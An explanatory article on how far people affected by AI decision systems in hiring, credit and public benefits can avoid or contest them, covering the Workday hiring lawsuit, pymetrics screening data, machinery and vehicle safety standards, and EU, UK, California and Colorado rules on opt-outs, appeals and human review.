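# Whether affected people can avoid or contest an AI system, as a safety property

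## What does it mean to avoid or contest an AI system?

The *avoidability* of an AI system that helps make decisions about people is how far a person can stay outside its effect without unreasonable expense or difficulty. Its *contestability* is how far a person can challenge a decision and get it corrected if it is wrong. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, public agencies to assess benefit claims, and lenders to approve or refuse credit. The people affected seldom chose the system. Several laws and ethical guidelines give them some right to refuse or appeal, but they may be unable to use that right, so its existence does not show that the system is safer.

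### The applicant, the employer and the vendor

*Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a man over 40 who sent more than 100 applications to companies that used the hiring platform of Workday, a software vendor, and was rejected every time. Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its AI tools unfairly penalise older candidates. In such a case, the applicant is the *affected person*, someone about whom an AI system helps make a decision, whether or not they use the system. Each employer is a *deployer*, the body that uses the system on affected people, and the vendor is a *developer*, the organisation that builds the model or system. A rejection is an *adverse decision*, one that denies, ends or reduces something the person sought or had.

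Who made the decision is in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court in November 2026 that it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that two different companies built the three features at issue. The court had earlier allowed that Workday might be the employers' "agent". It found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

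An applicant who wants to refuse the screening or dispute its result therefore has to work out whom to ask. Many will not know there was any screening to refuse. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Workday's filing, the company argues that the applicants cannot show harm from its software because they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that description is accurate, applicants also could not tell from the outcome whether an AI feature had played any part.

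### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for what dissatisfied people can do: "exit" means leaving, and "voice" means complaining and pressing for change. Avoiding an AI system is a kind of exit before the decision, while contesting its decision is a kind of voice afterwards.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article that revisits his 1970 book of the same name, Hirschman (1974) corrected his earlier view that exit is easy while voice takes time and effort. He conceded that exit can be expensive, even for a firm that simply wants to change a specialised supplier. He also expected safety problems to bring out voice. Customers who dislike the taste of a food product buy another, whereas a health hazard makes some of them protest. Where buyers know far less than sellers, as with medicines, he thought neither response was likely to protect them adequately,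 and he favoured some public intervention or self-policing by sellers. Job applicants scored by an undisclosed tool are at least as badly placed as those buyers.

Applicants also lack the leverage of Hirschman's customers, who take revenue with them when they leave and so give the firm a reason to improve. Workday's customers are employers, so when an applicant walks away, the vendor loses nothing directly and the employer loses one application among many. Even when paying customers leave, Hirschman noted, a firm learns little compared with what it learns from a complaint. It may learn nothing if people circulate between equally poor suppliers, each of which gains customers as fast as it loses them. Avoidance may still protect the person who manages it, but it is a weak way to get the system repaired for everyone else.

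### Four ways to stay outside the system

A job seeker can most easily avoid an AI system by applying to another employer, but this works only if that employer reaches its own judgment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the extreme case of this worry, in which a person who fails at one firm fails at every firm because they all screen with the same algorithm. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa coined the phrase "algorithmic blackballing" for this outcome.

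Real labour markets fall short of that extreme. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines how far short, using records from pymetrics, a vendor whose models screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 yields "do not recommend", after which a human recruiter is unlikely to consider the application. About 42% of applications received this result.

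Of the people who applied to four of these positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had rejected 42% of its applicants independently of the others, the figure would have been about 3%. That is a rough estimate, but the study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual selection rate, was also below the observed figure at every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a single performance can affect applications to several employers.

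Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, with no single vendor in between. The rejections in that experiment looked independent. The contrast is suggestive but weaker than it seems, because the economists made their invented candidates about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Some of the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore come from separate models agreeing about weak candidates.

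Most applicants can eventually get a recommendation if they keep applying. In a simulation of 939 applicants' results on 495 pymetrics models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But to bring the risk of failing everywhere below one in a thousand, applicants needed 25 applications to positions like those they had already tried, compared with 10 if the results had been independent. A recommendation only places them in the pool that a recruiter considers. Most people in the data had applied just once, and they could also try employers that did not use pymetrics. Applying elsewhere therefore protects most applicants, but it gives little protection to a small group who cannot know that they belong to it.

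An *opt-out* is a formal way to refuse the AI system and have another process handle the case. Its value depends on that other process. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, more than recruiters could feasibly read by hand. An employer with that many applications could offer an opt-out with little effort by leaving the applications of everyone who used it unread.

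Someone who opts out of an AI system needs a *human alternative*, a process run by people that replaces the automated one. Such a process can exist without any form to fill in, as when a shop manager takes applications over the counter. It keeps the applicant outside the system's effect only if the person in charge decides without the system's score. A recruiter who sees the system's "do not recommend" at the top of a file is still part of the automated process.

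People can also avoid the system completely by not applying for the job. This may spare them an intrusive test or the disclosure of personal data, but it leaves them without the job, just as a rejection would. Repeated failure can push people towards this choice, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that some may leave the labour force. A deployer that counted only its adverse decisions would see fewer of them as discouraged people stopped applying, and could mistake the drop for an improvement.

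Avoiding an AI system protects people when it leaves them with an adequate alternative. *Meaningful refusal* also requires that people know they can refuse, can afford to, and suffer no penalty for it. An opt-out can exist on paper and still fail any of these conditions.

### Disputing the decision or changing to suit it

A person can respond to a decision by seeking recourse or by contesting it. *Recourse* means making changes to get a better decision next time, such as paying off an old debt or earning a certificate, without disputing the first decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse, which presumes that the decision is valid, from contestability, which starts from the possibility that it is wrong and involves looking for evidence to overturn it.

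To define "wrong" precisely, they separate three decisions about the same person. Let *y* be what the decision maker wants to know but cannot observe, such as whether an applicant would do the job well (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let τ be the probability above which the decision maker is willing to say yes.

- The *normatively correct* decision is simply *y*: accept the people who would do the job well.
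- The *epistemically correct* decision is to accept when *p*(*x*) > τ, where *x* stands for the applicant's true characteristics and *p*(*x*) for the true probability of success among people who share them.
- The *actual* decision is to accept when *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is whatever the file happens to contain.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and an applicant's true record gives a 0.6 chance of success. The file omits two years of experience, the model returns 0.4, and the employer rejects the applicant, who can contest the decision by proving the missing years. Suppose instead that the file is complete and 0.4 is the right probability, but this applicant would have done well. The employer has followed its own rule and still misjudged the applicant, who can show this only with evidence from outside the file, such as a work sample. In either case, recourse would require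 the applicant to earn another qualification, at their own expense, to make up for someone else's mistake. If the decision was right, however, an honest appeal would fail, so recourse may be the only thing that helps.

The pymetrics hiring system shows how little room applicants can have to contest a rejection or change the outcome. Its models estimate how closely a person's gameplay resembles that of current staff, not whether the person would do the job well, and an applicant who sees only a rejection has no way to challenge it on that basis. Recourse is also limited because the inputs are cognitive traits, which are hard to change, and applicants must wait 330 days to play the games again.

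Freiesleben and colleagues consider only decisions that are mistaken by the decision maker's own standards. A person may also object to the standards themselves, or to the use of an algorithm at all. Australia's 2019 draft AI ethics principles covered such objections too, calling for an efficient process to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on that draft from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. The respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it exists to protect individuals.

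Lyons and colleagues hold that people need more than an explanation to contest a decision; they also need a way to object and a procedure for re-examining the decision. The usual procedure is *human review*, in which a person with the authority and information to change the result re-examines the decision. Some designers use "contestable" more broadly, for systems that stay open to human intervention from development onwards.

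### One person's appeal and many people's

An individual appeal can correct one decision if the person can see what went wrong, but discrimination often shows up only across many decisions. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a selection process deserves scrutiny when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black candidates and 58.3% of those from white candidates, a ratio of about 0.9, which passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, which no rejected applicant could have discovered from their own file. Those positions had received about 26% of all Black candidates' applications.

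People can pool such cases in a collective challenge. In May 2025 the court in the Workday case provisionally let applicants over 40 pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people joined. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and that the question of its effect on older people was common to the whole group.

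Workday now wants the court to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argues that there is "no evidence" its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of members. The court will hear the motion in March 2027, nearly two years after it first let the group proceed.

Applicants who join forces still need records that they do not hold. Everyone would benefit from a better policy, so each person is also tempted to leave the effort to others. Hirschman described this problem for public causes generally. But a successful collective challenge can change the system for people who never complained, which an individual appeal seldom does.

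### When refusal or appeal counts as safety

A *safety property* here is a feature of a deployed AI system that lowers the probability or severity of harm. (In formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, the term has the narrower meaning of a condition that no run of a program may violate.) Avoidability would qualify by keeping people away from a faulty system before it harms them. Contestability would qualify mainly by shortening the time for which a wrong decision stands. A job applicant needs a correction quickly, because one that arrives after the employer has filled the post may be worth very little.

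Formal rights do not guarantee either effect. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that US states using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal, although the constitution promises due process. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users by the researcher Sarah Myers West. Of these, 230 had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Many had trouble doing so, often because they could find no instructions, and some complained that they never got a reply.

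Three measures help distinguish protections that work from those that exist only on paper. The *take-up rate* is the share of people entitled to opt out or appeal who do so. The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer fully or partly reverses. *Residual harm* is the harm that remains after opt-outs and appeals, including harm to people who never learned that they could object. Evidence from hiring, welfare and credit is needed to show whether opt-outs and appeals reduce this harm in practice.

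## Which safety standards and laws treat refusal or appeal as protection?

Standards for machines and cars accept less reliable safety controls where people can avoid harm. Data-protection and AI laws more often give people a right to refuse an automated decision or appeal it. The two approaches can conflict, because a system rated as lower risk because people can avoid it or appeal its decisions may then need fewer safeguards.

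### Machines and cars

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machinery, helps designers decide how reliable a safety control, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it, must be. For each hazard, the designer imagines the machine without that control and judges whether the injury would be slight (S1) or serious and usually irreversible (S2), whether people would be exposed seldom or briefly (F1) or often or for long periods (F2), and whether they would have some possibility of avoiding the hazard or limiting the harm (P1) or almost none (P2). A branching diagram called a risk graph converts these judgments into a required performance level, from *a* (least demanding) to *e* (most demanding).

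| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure (S1, F1) | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure (S1, F2) | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure (S2, F1) | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure (S2, F2) | d | e |

A press that could crush a hand and that a worker feeds all day, for example, is rated S2 and F2. If the press closes slowly enough for the worker to see it coming and pull away, the designer may choose P1, and the control must reach level *d*. If it closes too fast for that, P2 applies and the control must reach level *e*. Level *d* allows one to ten dangerous failures of the control per ten million hours of operation, and level *e* allows a tenth of that.

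Designers are supposed to choose P1 only where people have a realistic chance of escaping the hazard. They consider whether people can recognise it, how fast it develops, whether there is room to get away, and how much training or supervision people have. By these criteria, software that scores job applicants without their knowledge would rate P2, even if the employer's privacy policy mentioned an opt-out.

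ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a similar parameter called controllability. It covers the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle, so it includes some who never chose to use the car. A fault is in class C1 if at least 99% of the people involved could normally avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. Engineers combine this with a severity class from S1 to S3 and an exposure class from E1 to E4. In the standard's table, a fault whose three class numbers add up to 10 needs the strictest safety level, D; a sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums need only ordinary quality management. A potentially fatal fault (S3) in a situation that arises on almost every journey (E4) therefore needs level D if fewer than 90% of people could normally avoid the harm, but only level B if at least 99%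 could.

Carmakers can support such a claim with tests on drivers. Under ISO 26262 guidance, 20 successful test runs out of 20 count as reasonable evidence for class C2. If only 86% of drivers could avoid the harm, all 20 runs would succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 successes make a much lower figure unlikely. By the same calculation, showing that 99% could avoid it would take about 300 runs without a failure. None of the AI rules described below requires comparable evidence that people can opt out in practice or win a justified appeal.

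### Injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid

US consumer law considers whether consumers could have avoided an injury when deciding whether a business practice is lawful. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, may declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, the injury is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves", and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A company therefore has a complete defence to a claim of unfairness if it can show that its customers could reasonably have avoided the injury.

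That defence is harder to use than it sounds. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered tractors that could spray hot fuel over an operator who loosened the fuel cap. The manual warned against removing the cap from a hot tractor, but the FTC held that knowing how to avoid the harm was not enough, because people also have to understand why they need to. A notice that software "may assist" with a decision has the same weakness if readers cannot tell what they would risk by ignoring it.

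In *Orkin* (1988), a federal appeals court said consumers might avoid an injury by acting beforehand, if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it, or by limiting the damage later, if they know of a way to do so. The first corresponds closely to opting out and the second to appealing. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), another appeals court considered people whose bank accounts fraudsters had taken money from, using cheques made on a company's website. Many victims had never dealt with the company. Some could get their money back from their banks, but the court still found the injury unavoidable, partly because getting it back took considerable time, trouble and money.

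The FTC applied the test to an AI system in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had not told shoppers about the system, so they could hardly have avoided it. The company settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

### Avoidability in AI risk ratings

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, published its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* in 2022 to help governments compare systems. One criterion, "optionality and redress", records whether users can opt out of a system and whether they can challenge or correct its output. The framework does not score the answers. Its term "users" also fits a recruiter who uses hiring software better than the applicant whom the software assesses.

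In the European Union, avoidability can help determine which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including recruitment, eligibility for essential public benefits and credit scoring. The EU AI Act's *Article 7* lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, add uses to that list after considering eleven criteria. Four of them concern refusal or correction:

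- how far people depend on the outcome, particularly because they cannot reasonably opt out for practical or legal reasons;
- how much power the deployer has over them, and how vulnerable they are because of their knowledge, age, or economic or social circumstances;
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome;
- whether existing EU law already provides effective redress, leaving aside claims for damages.

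The article does not assign weights to these criteria, so even a good opt-out would be only one consideration among several. It also bars the Commission from treating an outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. For example, if a benefits agency wrongly stopped someone's payments and the interruption damaged their health, the agency could not argue that the harm was easily reversible because it repaid them six months later.

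The Commission must consider the same criteria when it removes a use from the list. Better opt-outs and appeals could therefore help exempt a system from the high-risk duties, including those that protect people who never opt out or appeal. To prevent this, the Commission may remove a use only if the system no longer poses any significant risk and the removal does not reduce the overall level of protection.

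Canada's federal government attaches numbers to a similar judgment. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces two scores. The raw impact score rises with the risks of the project, including how hard the effects of a decision are to reverse. The mitigation score rises with protections, including a process for challenging decisions and a way for staff to override the system. The tool expresses each score as a percentage of its maximum and combines them as follows:

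- If the mitigation score is below 80%, the final score equals the raw score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the final score is 0.85 × the raw score.

A final score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims has a raw score of 56% and a mitigation score of 78%. The mitigation score is too low to reduce the raw score, so the system stays at Level III. If the department sets up an appeal process and this raises the mitigation score to 81%, the final score becomes 0.85 × 56 = 47.6%, which is Level II. With a raw score of 62%, the same improvement would give 52.7%, and the system would stay at Level III.

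At Level III a human must make the final decision, while at Level II the system may decide without direct human involvement. A department could therefore add an appeal process, drop from Level III to Level II, and gain permission to remove the human from the original decision. People who appealed might be better protected, but everyone else would lose a check that they had not needed to request. The credit lowers a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is a little above a boundary. For Level III, that means a raw score of up to about 58%.

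### The right to refuse in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice, which has applied the article to credit scores, reads it as a ban that protects people whether or not they object.

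The ban in Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person is protected by appeal rather than refusal, and must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

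How much protection remains depends on what "necessary" means. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. Under this proposal, a lender could more easily automate loan decisions and offer applicants only an appeal.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The near-ban now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, organisations may use full automation on most of the usual legal grounds, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British job applicant can therefore challenge an automated rejection, although the near-ban no longer applies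 in most cases.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People can ask deployers of most Annex III systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike GDPR Article 22, the right also covers decisions that a human made with a system's help. It doesn't let people opt out or appeal, although an explanation could help someone appeal under another law.

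The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, now begin on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those are inside that chapter. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

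### California's opt-out and its exceptions

In the United States, the clearest official statement of a right to refuse is the White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and should have access to someone who can quickly fix problems. In 2024 the White House budget office applied part of this to federal agencies, requiring them to offer an opt-out, where practicable, from many AI systems that affect people's rights. In April 2025 the new administration replaced that policy with one that kept human review and appeals but dropped the opt-out.

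Binding rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) require businesses to let people opt out when automated technology makes a "significant decision" about their finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The opt-out is narrower than the agency first proposed. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Under the rules, a business must give notice before it processes someone's data, and the notice must explain how the business will decide if the person opts out. It must offer at least two ways to opt out, with few steps and no need to create an account. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop within 15 business days and tell its suppliers to do the same. It may not retaliate, and it generally has to wait a year before asking the person to reconsider. These provisions meet most of the conditions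 for meaningful refusal. But the opt-out section sets no standard for the quality or speed of the alternative, so a business could comply while making people who opt out wait much longer.

A business need not offer the opt-out at all in three situations:

- It lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output, considers the evidence they provide and has authority to change the decision.
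- It uses the system solely to assess someone's ability to perform in a job or educational programme, as part of hiring or admissions, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.
- It uses the system solely to allocate work or set pay, and the system meets the same two conditions.

The business chooses whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal, and under the exceptions for hiring and for work and pay, it need not offer either one. An applicant rejected by an automated test may therefore have only the right to be told about the system and to ask for an explanation. The applicant also cannot easily check whether the employer qualifies for the exception, since one person's file seldom reveals discrimination.

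The rules also leave out many systems that assist human decision-makers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that an earlier draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. In response to public comments, the agency limited the rules to technology that replaces human involvement. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions.

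A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The rules require nearly the same of an appeal reviewer. A business can therefore avoid the opt-out rules by involving a qualified person in every decision, or it can automate the decisions and provide such a person only for appeals. If a lender automatically refuses 10,000 applicants and 300 of them appeal, its reviewers examine 300 cases instead of at least 10,000. Offering appeals is a cheap way for the lender to comply when few applicants appeal, which is also when appeals correct the fewest mistakes.

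The agency also dropped a proposed duty to notify people after an adverse decision, which affects those who might want to appeal or ask why they lost. They can still request an explanation, but they must remember the earlier notice or work out for themselves that a system was involved. The rules also apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing such data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

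### Colorado's limited right to human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces a 2024 AI law that never came into force. After an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced, a person may ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate data and for "meaningful human review", but the bill contains no opt-out. The deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days of making the decision.

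The act defines the review more strictly than many appeal rules do. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, and have enough information to understand the system's output and its limits. They must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can correct only inaccurate data, not opinions, predictions or scores.

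That limit may matter most where deployers rely most on automation. An employer with thousands of applicants for one post could argue that reviewing every disputed rejection would cost too much, even though it adopted the system partly to avoid the cost of human review. A lender with a few large business loans to consider would find that argument harder to make.

State officials are still writing the rules that will determine how much the limit allows. The law firm Seyfarth reported that draft rules from August 2026 listed factors for judging commercial reasonableness and presumed in some cases that a deployer should offer a review. Where feasible, the reviewer would be independent of the original decision maker and able to work without the automated system.

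Businesses object to this level of detail. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the revised October draft goes further. This summary omits the act's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The privacy group EPIC argues instead that the draft rules still let deployers avoid responsibility.

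The two sides also disagree about which decisions should trigger the right. Under the October draft, the state would presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision maker saw the system's output about the person and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw objects that this would cover a reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. But the deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer did so, while an applicant would have almost no way to prove that the system influenced the reviewer. California's approach is very different, because its opt-out rules don't apply when a human is properly involved in the decision.

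Enforcement may be light at first. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new rights, usually after giving the business 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature funded less than half of one additional position for this work. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said the office will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". People can still sue under existing discrimination law.

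A lawsuit over the earlier Colorado law has left some doubt about when enforcement will begin. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after the AI company xAI challenged that law in court in April 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still gave 1 January as the deadline for complying with the new law.

### A human check that nobody has to request

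Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law on 30 September 2026 that protects workers from automated discipline and dismissal. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, but it gives workers no opt-out or appeal. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant information, such as the worker's output, personnel file or witness interviews. If the human cannot corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

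The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the result. The worker can also request a description of their own data that the system used. California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation. Once either shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system. The law applies from 1 July 2027 and covers only employees, not job applicants.

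This design does not depend on how many workers appeal. A worker who does not know about the system, or is afraid to complain, receives the same check as one who would have appealed. Its weakness is that the worker has no right to present evidence before the human reviewer reaches a conclusion. For example, a worker flagged by software for low productivity may know that a scanner was broken that week, and an appeal would let them say so even if the employer's files have no record of it.

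### The rules compared

| Rule and start date | Opt-out | Appeal | Explanation | Main exceptions or limits | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, May 2018 | Default ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means | Yes, where a contract or consent permits the decision | Yes, about the logic involved | Contract, legal authorisation, explicit consent | Data-protection authorities; individuals in court |
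| UK Articles 22A–22D, February 2026 | Near-ban only for especially sensitive data | Yes | Yes, about the decision | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | UK data regulator; individuals in court |
| EU AI Act Article 86, practical start uncertain before December 2027 | No | No | Yes, on request | High-risk systems only; not critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| California Privacy Protection Agency rules, January 2027 | Yes, by default | If the business chooses it instead of an opt-out | Yes, on request | Hiring and admissions; work allocation and pay; human involvement | Privacy agency; attorney general |
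| Colorado General Assembly's SB 26-189, January 2027 | No | Human review, if commercially reasonable | Yes, within 30 days of an adverse decision | Many insurers and healthcare bodies; fraud prevention | Attorney general only |
| California's SB 947, July 2027 | No | No, but a human must corroborate the decision | Notice with the decision; own data on request | Job applicants; union agreements that waive the law | Labor Commissioner; public prosecutors |

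### Has appeal replaced refusal?

Some governments protect appeals more than opt-outs. The United States no longer instructs federal agencies to offer opt-outs, but still instructs them to offer appeals. The United Kingdom made a similar change for most automated decisions. In California, a business can choose to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. For a business that makes many decisions, this will often be cheaper than running a second process for everyone who opts out.

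Colorado fits this pattern less well. The 2024 law that SB 26-189 replaced was also built around appeals, so the new act did not remove a general right to refuse. The separate Colorado Privacy Act still lets consumers opt out of profiling for significant decisions, and several other states have similar laws. Minnesota's also lets people question the result and learn what they could have done to get a different one, which combines contestability with recourse. Colorado's opt-out does not cover people acting as employees or job applicants, so the new act's human review gives them a protection where state law offered little. New York City's Local Law 144 does not give job applicants a right to refuse automated screening either, since employers must tell them how to request an alternative but need not provide one.

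An appeal is not a full substitute for refusal, because the person is still exposed to the first decision. Someone who appeals has already lost the job, loan or payment, at least for a time, while someone who opts out avoids both the wrong result and the wait for a correction, and can keep personal data out of the system. But an appeal can address a mistake that nobody foresaw, and it does not require people to judge in advance whether a human would treat them better. GDPR Article 22 reflects this difference by requiring a way to contest the decision where it allows automated decisions based on contract or consent.

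The newer US rules also protect people in a third way, by having a human take part before the decision is final. In California, this could limit workers' other rights from July 2027. If the person who corroborates a dismissal understands the system, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result, the decision may no longer count as automated under the privacy agency's rules. The worker would then get a human check without asking for one, but would have no right under those rules to opt out before the decision or appeal it afterwards.

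## How much harm can an opt-out or an appeal remove?

Opt-outs and appeals mainly help the people who use them, so they often remove much less harm than a high success rate suggests. In health insurance for older Americans, for example, more than 80% of appeals against refusals of care succeed. But when government auditors checked a random sample of refusals, they found that insurers had corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones within three months.

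### A model of appeals

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person learns about the decision and the right to challenge it, files the appeal, and wins. Let *n* be the chance that someone with a wrong decision receives usable notice, *a* the chance that they then appeal, and *v* the chance that they win. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is

*c* = *n* × *a* × *v*

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 80% receive usable notice, a quarter of those appeal, and reviewers side with 90% of the appellants, the appeals process corrects 180 of the refusals (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.18). Perfect reviewers would raise the number to 200, whereas doubling the share who appeal would raise it to 360.

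People also suffer harm while they wait. Let *H* be the harm if the wrong decision stands for good, and *d* the fraction of it that the person has already suffered when the correction arrives. The average residual harm for each wrong decision is then

*R* = *H* × [1 − *c*(1 − *d*)]

If *d* is 0.3, the lender's appeals remove 0.18 × 0.7 = 12.6% of the harm, and 87.4% remains. If the correction comes too late to help, *d* is 1 and appeals remove none of the harm. A fuller account would also count the time and money that appellants spend, whether they win or lose.

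### A model of opt-outs

For an opt-out, let *t* be the take-up rate, *h*₁ the expected harm to a person whom the AI system assesses, and *h*₂ the expected harm under the alternative, including any delay or penalty for refusing. The average gain for each person entitled to opt out is

*G* = *t* × (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects 10% of suitable job applicants and human recruiters wrongly reject 8%. If 50 of 1,000 suitable applicants opt out, recruiters are expected to wrongly reject 4 of them, where the AI would have rejected 5. This lowers the expected total from 100 wrong rejections to 99. But if recruiters fill the post after reading only half of the 50 files, they wrongly reject 27 of these applicants, made up of the 25 whose files they didn't read and 2 of the 25 whose files they did. The opt-out then increases the total by 22.

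The two harm figures must describe the people who opt out, who may differ from the average applicant. For example, a system that scores recorded speech might wrongly reject 40% of suitable applicants with a speech impairment. If all 50 people who opted out were suitable applicants with a speech impairment, and recruiters rejected only 8% of them, the opt-out would prevent 16 wrong rejections. Researchers have studied the size of the difference between the two figures in hiring by comparing offer rates after AI and human interviews.

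### Prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed monthly payment per member. Insurers keep what they do not spend, so they may have an incentive to refuse care. Nearly all of these plans require *prior authorisation* for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it will pay.

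The health-policy research organisation KFF analysed insurers' own returns in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Appeals therefore reversed about 9.3% of denials (0.115 × 0.807), or roughly 380,000. About 90,000 appeals failed, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

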